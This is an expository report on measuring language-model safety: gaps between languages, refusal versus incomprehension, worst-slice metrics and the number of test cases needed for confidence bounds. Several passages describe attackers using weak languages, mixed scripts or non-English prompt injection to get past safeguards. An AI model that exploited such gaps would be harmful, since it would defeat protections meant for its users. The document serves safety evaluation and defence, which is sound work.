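The gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. After accounting for each language's general effect, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although bad translations were over-represented among the most extreme gaps. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a prompt that referred to a US Social Security number.

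In the study, English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, which complicates the usual claim that safety gets worse outside English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude, so the number of separate models is much smaller than 22. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension explained little of this gap. Only 2.2% of the audited Grok responses showed it, and after a correction English was still 6 to 9 points worse than the low-resource languages. GPT models more often failed in Swahili or Javanese.

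Nobody has explained the reversal. The prompts may work best in English because they were written in it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the pattern recurred on a second test that used a different translation method. Writing prompts in another language and translating them into English would test this explanation more directly.

The equation is poorly suited to finding a model's worst slice because it has no term for one model failing on one topic in one language. The prompt-specific gap τᵢL is the same for every model, and a model's handicap δⱼL is the same for every prompt, so Llama 3's failure on Italian tax crime would mostly end up in the unexplained remainder. The method is better for finding prompts that give unusual results in translation, and could be very useful for that. To find the worst slice, an evaluator still needs the plain table of failure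 rates by category and language.

### Refusing and failing to understand

A model can have a low failure rate because it recognizes harmful requests and refuses them, or because it gives irrelevant answers. Choi and colleagues count these outcomes separately in XL-SafetyBench. Their grader labels each response an attack success (including partial or indirect help), a refusal that recognizes the intent, or "neutral safe" (irrelevant or incoherent).

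The neutral-safe rate was close to zero for the ten leading international models tested, but much higher for some of the 27 models built for particular countries. Across those 27, attack success and neutral-safe responses had a correlation of −0.81, so the models that seemed safest often failed to engage. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the three outcomes add up to 100%. More directly, of seven local models with attack success below 35%, four gave more neutral-safe responses than real refusals. The French model CroissantLLM had an attack success rate of only 8.0%, but scored near chance on a test of general knowledge.

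Smaller models show the same problem in other tests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger models, the share of refusals ranged from 70% to 91% across languages.

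Harmless prompts help to expose off-target answers, because these can't be mistaken for caution when there is nothing to refuse. *TukaBench*, a 2026 benchmark for African languages, includes harmless requests as well as attacks. Models gave more off-target answers to the harmless requests in African languages than in English.

A model that cannot follow a request in Javanese gives little help to someone asking in Javanese, so its low failure rate in that language is accurate, not a measurement error. But this protection could disappear when the developer improves the model's Javanese, unless the model also learns to refuse.

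### Seven languages and the rest

Anthropic's seven languages reach a very large number of people, but all seven also have a lot of text online. Researchers also tend to choose languages with a lot of online text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies whose datasets covered 111 languages in total. Nearly 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the class with the most digital resources, and fewer than 8% included one from the class with the fewest.

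Some information carries over between languages. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues left out one language and predicted its results from the other nine, their model gave a safe response a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Knowing which models are weak and which prompts are hard evidently helps predict results in a new language. A model that often fails in all seven of Anthropic's languages will probably fail in an eighth.

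The reverse inference is much weaker. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) discusses older results for Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Vicuna gave harmless responses to 94.0% of prompts in English and 90.6% in French, but to only 18.4% in Bengali. A tester who used Anthropic's seven languages would have seen low scores in Arabic (43.4%) and Hindi (36.8%), but would not have known how much lower the Bengali score was. A tester who used only European languages might not have noticed a problem.

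Good results in a language also depend on the kind of prompt. On Anthropic's test, Opus 4.6 had its highest harmless rate, 99.87%, in Arabic. On XL-SafetyBench, its worst result by far was on the Arabic prompts for the United Arab Emirates, where 21.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.0% on the US prompts. The XL-SafetyBench prompts are both local and deliberately disguised, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. But a nearly perfect score on straightforward requests translated into Arabic is poor evidence of how a model will handle adversarial requests written for an Arabic-speaking country.

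The seven-language table is therefore good evidence about ordinary requests in those seven languages but weak evidence that the model is safe in Javanese or Swahili.

### Government tests and weapons risks

Testing even ten languages takes a lot of organization, as the joint government exercise shows. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Human annotators reviewed the responses, and their judgment overrode the automated grader's. The human review was worthwhile because the annotators and the grader disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese.

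The average share of acceptable responses was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Other languages generally scored slightly lower than English, but the ranking varied by type of harm. Jailbreak protection was weakest, with about 50% of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best non-English language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

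An acceptable response had to be both relevant and safe, so a low score could reflect incoherent responses as well as unsafe ones. In Telugu, a question about a person's parents got an incoherent story about a film star. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for such cases. They also found that models often avoid saying no directly in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where doing so would seem impolite. A grader that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of those refusals. Most results come from a single run of two models that are now old, and Vij and colleagues present the results as indicative.

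The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws on this exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief proposes practices and reports no new measurements. It cites Zhang, Patel and colleagues as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, which is correct for some models, but it does not mention that others did worse in English.

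For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum recommends measuring uplift, meaning how much more a user can do with the model than without it. This requires a baseline in each language. If little technical material exists in a language, a fairly basic answer may help its speakers more than it would help an English speaker. But a determined attacker can use translation software and English sources, so I think the baseline should include both.

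The choice of languages to test also depends on the threat. The Forum suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for a second tier, and a minimum safety floor for languages with few resources. It recommends broader coverage for jailbreaks, because an attacker can pick any language in which the safeguards are weak, however few people speak it. Weighting languages by their number of speakers therefore makes sense for estimating ordinary users' exposure, but not for this threat. Attackers may also mix languages in one prompt, write a language in another script, or write a prompt injection in a language other than English, all of which a test with one clean language per prompt would miss.

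Such tests are expensive because they need native speakers who are also experts in fields such as biology. Dangerous prompts can leak through outside translators and online translation services, and export controls may restrict who can read them. The Forum recommends keeping the prompts private, publishing results by language and harm category, and testing the bare model separately from the finished product. If only the product fails in Hindi, the cause may be a filter around the model.

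### A procedure for comparing languages

An evaluator with a limited budget could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Build a matched core.** Translate one set of prompts into every language and have a native speaker who did not do the translation check each one. If a prompt cannot be repaired in one language, drop it from all of them, so that the sets stay matched. Run each prompt several times, because Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models' responses vary more in low-resource languages.

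2. **Check comprehension.** Include harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, and count refusals, unsafe responses and irrelevant responses separately. In a separate conversation, ask the model to restate each request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes such a check on prompts with translated parts, in which Gemini correctly recovered both the request and the operation it was told to perform in 70.4% of cases.

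3. **Keep the prompts that the model misunderstood in the main result.** Understanding depends on the language, so removing them leaves a different and probably easier set of prompts in each language. A second calculation without them is still worth reporting as a check.

4. **Add prompts written natively.** Report them as their own slice, since they have no exact English counterpart. Translating some of them into English would also test whether prompts work best in the language in which somebody first wrote them.

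5. **Compare the matched prompts in pairs.** Translations of one prompt tend to pass or fail together, so two separate failure rates waste information. Count the prompts that fail only in the other language (b) and those that fail only in English (c). With n pairs, the difference in failure rates is (b − c) / n.

The same calculation works for any two versions of a prompt. One comparison in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* was limited to 130 pairs of partly Spanish prompts that Gemini had understood. The outcome differed within eight pairs, seven in one direction and one in the other. The difference is (7 − 1) / 130, or 4.6 points, and depends entirely on those eight pairs. If the change of wording had no effect, each of the eight would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

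## Choosing a measure of the worst slice

A full table of results by category, language and setting can hold dozens of failure rates, but someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants one or two numbers. Averaging the table hides the weak slices, so the obvious alternative is to report the highest failure rate. Machine learning researchers have long used the equivalent for accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group, and their experience shows when such a measure is useful and when it is misleading.

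### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a set of defined groups. It became popular because classifiers often learn shortcuts that work for most examples and fail for a few. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this called Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The paper also used CelebA, celebrity photographs in which the model has to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training images.

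Standard training minimizes the average loss, a numerical penalty for errors, over all training examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst:

minimize over models θ: max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here ℓ is the loss when model θ predicts the label y from the input x, and E_g is the average over group g. The maximum comes from the more general aim of doing well on every possible mixture of the groups. A model's loss on a mixture is a weighted average of its group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group.

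The same argument applies to a safety score. However a tester weights the defined slices, the aggregate failure rate can't exceed the worst-slice failure rate. The worst-slice rate is therefore useful to report alongside an aggregate whose weights are somewhat arbitrary.

The guarantee assumes that the mix of cases within each slice stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that, on CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of one existing method fell by about 34.7% when the mix within the smallest group changed.

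Sagawa and colleagues obtained these test accuracies:

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Standard, strong regularization | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong regularization | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

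Group DRO alone did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA because the network had fitted its training images perfectly. Training loss was close to zero in every group, so Group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. Strong regularization, a heavy penalty on large network weights, prevented this perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 86.7%, and average accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with standard training.

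With standard training, the same penalty raised average accuracy on CelebA by a percentage point but lowered worst-group accuracy. Someone who chose among these four models by average accuracy on CelebA would have picked the one with the lowest worst-group accuracy.

### Using the metric without the training method

These experiments used small, old networks and are now mainly of historical interest. An evaluator can use the metric without the training method. Group DRO needs access to the training process and a group label for every training example, whereas worst-group accuracy needs only labelled test cases and the model's answers. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) also separates measurement from training, because training for the worst case is often too expensive for large networks, while an evaluator can measure the worst case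 for any model, however its developer trained it.

The metric can still affect which model a developer releases. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for when to stop training without group labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15 points below the best available. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced the gap to 1.8 points. A developer who picks a release candidate by its aggregate safety score may similarly pass over a model that does better on its worst slice.

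Yang and colleagues also found that, across their models, worst-group accuracy had a strong negative correlation with worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. CelebA shows how this can happen. Every photograph in the group "blond men" has the correct answer "blond", so accuracy in that group is the share of blond men that the model labels blond. Labeling more men blond can raise that accuracy, but the model will then mislabel more dark-haired men.

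Over-refusal creates the same conflict in a safety test, so an evaluator who reports the worst-slice failure rate should also report the highest over-refusal rate of any slice.

Later work has not removed the trade-off that Yang and colleagues reported between worst-group accuracy and precision. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that models with higher accuracy on a group-balanced test also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between groups, with no explicit trade-off among these measures. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who had also found that balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy rise together.

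Researchers still use worst-group accuracy, but they sometimes average it. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the worst group's accuracy for each attribute, such as sex or age, and averages these minimums over attributes and then over datasets. If the worst group has 90% accuracy for one attribute and 50% for another, the average is 70%, and the reader can't tell from it that one group has only 50% accuracy.

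### Seven measures on one test

The maximum is not the only way to summarize the bad end of a table. Suppose that a model takes a test of 2,000 harmful prompts in eight slices, with these invented results:

| Slice | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 400 | 48 | 12% | 1 |
| Fraud | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1 |
| Hate speech | 300 | 3 | 1% | 1 |
| Medical advice | 300 | 30 | 10% | 2 |
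| Illegal drugs | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 8 | 4% | 8 |
| Weapons | 100 | 3 | 3% | 20 |
| Child exploitation | 100 | 1 | 1% | 20 |

The aggregate failure rate is 141 / 2,000, or about 7%. For simplicity, we treat every rate as exact. The failure rate in slice k is pₖ, its severity weight is sₖ, the number of slices is K, and the three highest rates, in order, are p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎ and p₍₃₎.

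| Measure | Formula | Result | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum failure rate | max pₖ | 20% (illegal drugs) | Finding the weakest slice |
| Mean of the worst three slices | (p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + p₍₃₎) / 3 | 14% | Seeing whether weakness extends beyond one slice |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 20% of cases | (1/α) Σ aₖpₖ, with α = 0.2 | 16% | Estimating results if use shifted toward the weakest slices |
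| Gap between best and worst | max pₖ − min pₖ | 19 points | Checking for equal treatment |
| Geometric mean of safe rates | [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)]^(1/K) | 93.1% | Scoring overall safety, with an extra penalty for near-total failure |
| Slices over a 5% limit | number of slices with pₖ > 5% | 3 | Seeing how many slices need work |
| Severity-weighted maximum | max sₖpₖ | 0.60 (weapons) | Finding where failures would do the most harm |

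The **maximum failure rate** is the easiest measure to explain and the hardest to dispute, but it depends on how the evaluator drew the slices. Merging illegal drugs with fraud would create a slice with 48 failures in 600 cases (8%), and the maximum would drop from 20% to 12%, the rate for privacy. The worst slice may also be one that nobody can act on. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, the category with the highest average unsafe rate was "Other", at 23.59%. Finally, the maximum doesn't reflect how the model does on the other slices. This model's failure rate could rise to 20% on all seven of them without changing the maximum.

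**Mean of the worst k slices.** Averaging several of the worst slices gives a steadier figure than using only the worst one. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Stylized Meta-Album* when choosing settings for image classifiers, partly because the lowest group accuracy tends to fall as groups are added. With 64 groups, choosing by the average of the three worst groups gave better final worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst group on five of six datasets. On bird photographs, it rose from 84.2% to 94.2%. With 16 groups, the average helped on three datasets and slightly hurt on three, so the advantage seems to depend on having many groups. A developer can improve this measure without improving the worst slice. Reducing failures on medical advice from 10% to 4% would lower the mean from 14% to 12% while the model still failed on a fifth of drug prompts.

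**Conditional value at risk** comes from finance, where it is the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. For slices, it is the average failure rate over a share α of the test, starting with cases from the slice with the highest failure rate, then the next highest, until they make up that share. In the formula, aₖ is the share of the whole test taken from slice k. With α = 20%, the calculation uses 200 drug cases and 200 privacy cases, which gives (0.1 × 20% + 0.1 × 12%) / 0.2 = 16%.

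Li and colleagues show that this figure is also the highest possible failure rate for any subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data. In their version, the evaluator picks attributes, such as age and race, and a second model estimates the expected loss for each combination of them, so the method can find bad combinations without a fixed list of groups. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest α = 5%, because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up that share of the data.

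They also reverse the calculation. The evaluator sets the highest acceptable failure rate and finds the smallest α that meets it. With a limit of 15%, the smallest α in the invented test is about 27%, so any subpopulation that makes up at least that share of the test meets the limit. Drug prompts, which are only 10% of the test, fail more often than the limit allows.

Because α is a share of the test, adding prompts that the model rarely fails lowers the result. If a tester added 2,000 hate speech prompts with the same 1% failure rate, the figure for the worst 20% would fall from 16% to 13.5%, although the model had not changed.

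Taking the worst 20% of individual cases, instead of the worst slice, adds no information to the aggregate failure rate if grades are pass-or-fail. The worst 400 cases would include all 141 failures and 259 passes, for a failure rate of 35%, which is the aggregate rate divided by 0.2. Sorting individual cases is informative only if the grader scores how harmful each response is. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scores responses to 700 harmful prompts this way, and reports percentiles of the harm scores as well as the share above a threshold.

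*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) also uses graded harm. It scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and averaged each model's harm scores over its worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The paper reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in this tail risk, but its summary table contains no such pair. Ranking the models by tail risk instead of average risk only swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tail risk therefore added little to the ranking of these models, though it could still matter for a model with a few extreme failures.

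The **gap between the best and worst slices** suits questions of fairness, such as whether a model serves speakers of two languages equally well. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses it, under the name "disparity", for models that hospitals might use. The gap is a poor measure of safety because it also shrinks when the best slice gets worse. A model that failed 20% of the time on every slice would have a gap of zero.

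**Geometric mean.** People choose a geometric mean because one very low score pulls it down sharply, but at ordinary failure rates the effect is tiny. Here the geometric mean of the safe rates is 93.1% and their ordinary mean is 93.4%, even with a 20% failure rate on drugs. Calculating it from failure rates would be worse, because a single slice with no failures would make the result zero, a perfect score. The composite in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) scales each component so that the worst of 12 models gets a zero, which makes that model's total zero. A model's total therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison.

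Counting the slices whose failure rate is over a limit is useful for planning repairs, but the count ignores how far over the limit each slice is. The failure rate on drugs, already over the limit at 20%, could rise to 60% without changing the count. A developer could also lower the count fastest by working on whichever slice is just above the limit.

**Severity-weighted maximum.** Only this measure ranks weapons, which have a failure rate of 3%, as the worst slice. That may well be the right priority, but it depends on giving weapons a weight of 20. Below about 13, illegal drugs would come first. No experiment can settle how many bad answers about drugs are as serious as one about weapons, so the evaluator should fix and publish the weights before running the test.

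For most evaluations, the maximum failure rate is the best headline measure, provided the evaluator defines the slices in advance and names the one with the highest rate. The mean failure rate of the three worst slices is a useful addition for tracking progress between model versions. Setting separate limits for the most serious slices is an easier way to account for severity than weighting, because readers can judge "no more than 1% on weapons" more easily than a weighted score of 0.60.

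### A benchmark of adolescent safety

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of the worst slices. Its benchmark, QH-Bench, includes 100 conversations of four turns each. Every conversation combines one of ten subjects, such as privacy or mental health, with one of ten "mechanisms", or ways that earlier turns make a later request risky. In "relational pressure", for instance, the user builds a relationship with the model and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. A grading model scores each conversation from −2, for clearly enabling a risk, to +2, for a safe and helpful response.

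For each of 13 open-weight models, Wang and colleagues compared the average score over all 100 conversations with the average over the model's two weakest mechanisms. The median gap was 0.73 points on this four-point range. GLM-4-32B had the best overall average, 1.31, but averaged 0.15 on its two weakest mechanisms. The smaller GLM-4-9B fell from 0.61, the score of a fairly safe model, to −0.85, the score of one that often makes risky behaviour easier.

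Some of the gap is due to chance, because each mechanism has only ten conversations and the comparison selects the two lowest averages. Judging by the spread of the scores, a model equally good at all ten mechanisms would show a gap of roughly half a point. But the mechanisms do differ in difficulty. Across the 13 models, 70.0% of the conversations with relational pressure received negative scores, compared with 32.3% of those in which the user asks for protective information and later uses it for harm. The figure of 0.73 suggests that averages hide weak mechanisms, but it is a less reliable measure of how much they hide.

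### Hard tests and weak safeguards

A raw maximum may identify the slice with the hardest test and miss the one with the weakest safeguard. Relational pressure, for example, may have the worst scores because models handle it badly or because its ten conversations happen to be harder than the others. The same uncertainty arises whenever slices differ in difficulty or grading rubric, which is why Anthropic warns against comparing risk areas in its conversation tests.

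Results for other models help to tell these apart. Mythos Preview failed in 6% of conversations about suicide and self-harm and 2% of those about child safety, so the raw maximum is the self-harm rate. But Opus 4.6 failed in 36% of the self-harm conversations and 2% of those about child safety. Mythos Preview had therefore improved more over Opus 4.6 on self-harm than on child safety, even though it still failed more often on self-harm.

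Single prompts show the same thing. Mythos Preview failed about four times as often on disordered eating as on suicide and self-harm. But its 1.80% failure rate on disordered eating was close to the rates for Opus 4.6 (1.45%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.93%), which suggests that the prompts or the rubric are harder in that category. On illegal substances, however, Opus 4.6 did far better on the same prompts, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the result, and the raw maximum did identify a real weakness of Mythos Preview.

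Shared failures are weaker evidence that a category is badly defined when the models have a common origin. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares four models that detect unsafe text, and all four did poorly on sensitive information, harmful advice and illicit acts. The paper attributes this to the category definitions, which is plausible, but the smaller models were trained on a larger model's labels, so they may also have learned its mistakes.

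An evaluator can correct for differences between slices by giving each slice its own limit or by comparing each result with a reference model. The table applies both methods to the invented test.

| Slice | Failure rate | Limit | Rate ÷ limit | Reference model | Rate ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12% | 15% | 0.8 | 12% | 1.0 |
| Fraud | 2% | 5% | 0.4 | 2% | 1.0 |
| Hate speech | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 1% | 1.0 |
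| Medical advice | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 8% | 1.25 |
| Illegal drugs | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 25% | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 4% | 5% | 0.8 | 1% | 4.0 |
| Weapons | 3% | 1% | 3.0 | 3% | 1.0 |
| Child exploitation | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 |

Weapons are the worst slice when measured against the limits, and illegal drugs are also over. Self-harm is the worst by far when the comparison is with the reference model, while drugs look better than expected. Both results are useful, because the model is too dangerous on weapons regardless of how other models perform, and its fourfold increase on self-harm suggests that something went wrong in training even though the rate is still within the limit.

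Limits are useful because they express what the evaluator is willing to accept, but somebody has to justify each number. A failure rate also means little without the rubric, so a limit of 5% might be unreasonable on a test with a deliberately strict grader. A new grader can also make the old limits obsolete.

Comparing a model with a reference model avoids much of this, because both face the same prompts and grader. AILuminate bases its grades on reference models for this reason. But the comparison hides weaknesses the models share. On the 15 QH-Bench prompts about adolescents meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults offline, every model received at least nine negative scores. InternLM2.5-20B, the best model on the benchmark's single prompts, received 12 (80%), compared with 79.0% for all models together. Its relative score would be almost exactly average, although most of its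 answers made a risky meeting easier to some degree.

Relative scores can also show patterns that are hard to see in the raw rates. GLM-4-32B received negative scores in 6 of its 10 conversations with relational pressure and in only 7 of the other 90. Across all models, the rates were 70% and about 48%. GLM-4-32B was much safer than average in the other conversations, but it lost most of that advantage when a user appealed to loyalty.

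Ratios become unstable when failure rates are very low. On child sexual abuse and exploitation, Mythos Preview failed 0.13% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 failed 0.05%. The difference is less than one case in a thousand and lies within the margins of error, though the ratio is 2.6. For such slices, it is better to report the difference in percentage points along with the ratio.

It makes the most sense to set absolute limits for the slices where a failure could do grave harm and to compare every slice with a reference model. A slice that fails either check deserves a closer look. The evaluator should keep the same reference model for several releases, because small declines can add up unnoticed if each model is compared only with its predecessor.

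### The worst of several attempts

A different kind of worst case concerns repeated attempts at one request. A user who gets a refusal can ask again, and an attacker may try hundreds of times. If a model has a probability q of failing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 2%, this is about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

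A slice's failure rate on single attempts doesn't determine what share of its prompts will produce a failure over repeated attempts. Suppose a model fails on 2% of single attempts in a slice. If it has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt, ten attempts per prompt will produce at least one failure on about 18% of the prompts. If it always fails on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest, the share stays at 2%. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to run each prompt several times and keep the results for each prompt separate.

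Anthropic's conversation tests also score each conversation by its worst moment, since one slip fails the whole conversation. A worst-slice measure compares failure rates across slices. The evaluator can combine the two, for example by reporting the slice with the highest share of prompts that produced at least one failure in ten attempts. Every slice must then have the same number of attempts per prompt. If a tester tries each weapons prompt a hundred times and each fraud prompt once, weapons may have the highest failure rate only because the model had more chances to fail.

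## How many test cases each slice needs

A real evaluator can't treat measured failure rates as exact, as the invented test of eight slices did. Its child exploitation slice had one failure in 100 cases, just within the limit of 1%. But a model that fails on 4% of such requests would fail at most once in 100 cases about 9% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs an upper confidence bound, a value calculated to be above the true failure rate with a stated confidence, usually 95%. The number of cases a slice needs depends mainly on how low that bound has to be.

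### When no case fails

Suppose that a model's true failure rate in a slice is p and that the evaluator draws n independent cases. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

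Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean cases, the bound is about 1%. The exact equation gives 299 clean cases for a bound of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

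Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model passes all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Of the eight test suites Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none could establish an upper bound of 0.1% even if all its prompts belonged to one slice.

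The 95% means that if an evaluator calculates many such bounds, the true rate will lie below at least 95% of them, provided the assumptions hold. Kaur suggests basing the standard of evidence on how bad each kind of mistake would be instead. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts with even odds between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the slice needs 915 clean cases. This standard is stricter because a clean result has to be 100 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would often fail the test too.

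### When some cases fail

With k failures in n cases, the exact upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the equation above. A spreadsheet can calculate it as BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k), the form used in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026). The table gives the number of cases needed to keep the bound within each limit.

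| Failures in the slice | Limit 5% | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% | Limit 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 |

With one failure, the child exploitation slice would therefore have needed 473 cases to support a limit of 1%. It had only 100, so the bound is 4.7%.

The evaluator should choose a row before the test. An evaluator who runs 299 cases and, if one fails, adds 174 to reach the 473 in the next row gives a bad model two chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

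A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 cases. If the test uses 473 cases and allows one failure, the same model passes 92% of the time.

For its harder, English-only test, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas for Opus 4.6, but ran only 1,000 in each for Mythos Preview. If every prompt were independent, this reduction would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.06% to 0.3% in an area with no failures. Most areas probably had some failures, since both models failed on a little over 0.8% of the whole test. In an area with a measured rate of 0.8%, the bound would be 1.04% with 5,000 prompts (40 failures) and 1.44% with 1,000 (8 failures). With 1,000 prompts, Anthropic could still show that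 such an area is below a limit of 2%, but it couldn't show that an area is below 0.1%, even if the area had no failures.

A limit of 0.01% is impractical to test for most slices with this method. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates very low failure rates on mathematical problem templates with fewer samples than plain testing needs. In its tests, failures often concentrated on a few values of the numbers in a problem. Harmful requests lack such well-defined parameters, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for them.

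### The usual margin of error

Most evaluation reports use a different formula. With a measured failure rate p̂, the 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends margins of this kind for language model tests. They rest on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The bell curve is a poor approximation when failure rates are near zero. If no case fails, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so even a test of five prompts would seem to prove perfect safety.

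One of Anthropic's cards gives Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate without a system prompt as "0%" with no margin, although the other models in the table have one. If that set held 3,000 independent prompts, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.1%. The Mythos Preview card reports a refusal rate of 0.01% ± 0.02%, a range that extends below zero, and appropriate behaviour in 94% ± 7% of self-harm conversations, a range that extends above 100%. The scores and margins on the self-harm test suggest about 50 conversations per model, so 94% probably means three failures in 50. The exact upper bound on the failure rate would then be 14.8%.

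Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The intervals do worse on safety tests, where the true rate is usually near 0 or 100%. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so intervals from such tests contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

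Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For safety tests, the expected number of failures is a better guide to whether the formula is reliable than the number of questions. A slice of 5,000 prompts with a true failure rate of 0.02% has one expected failure, so the formula is as unreliable there as it is for 100 prompts with a failure rate of 1%.

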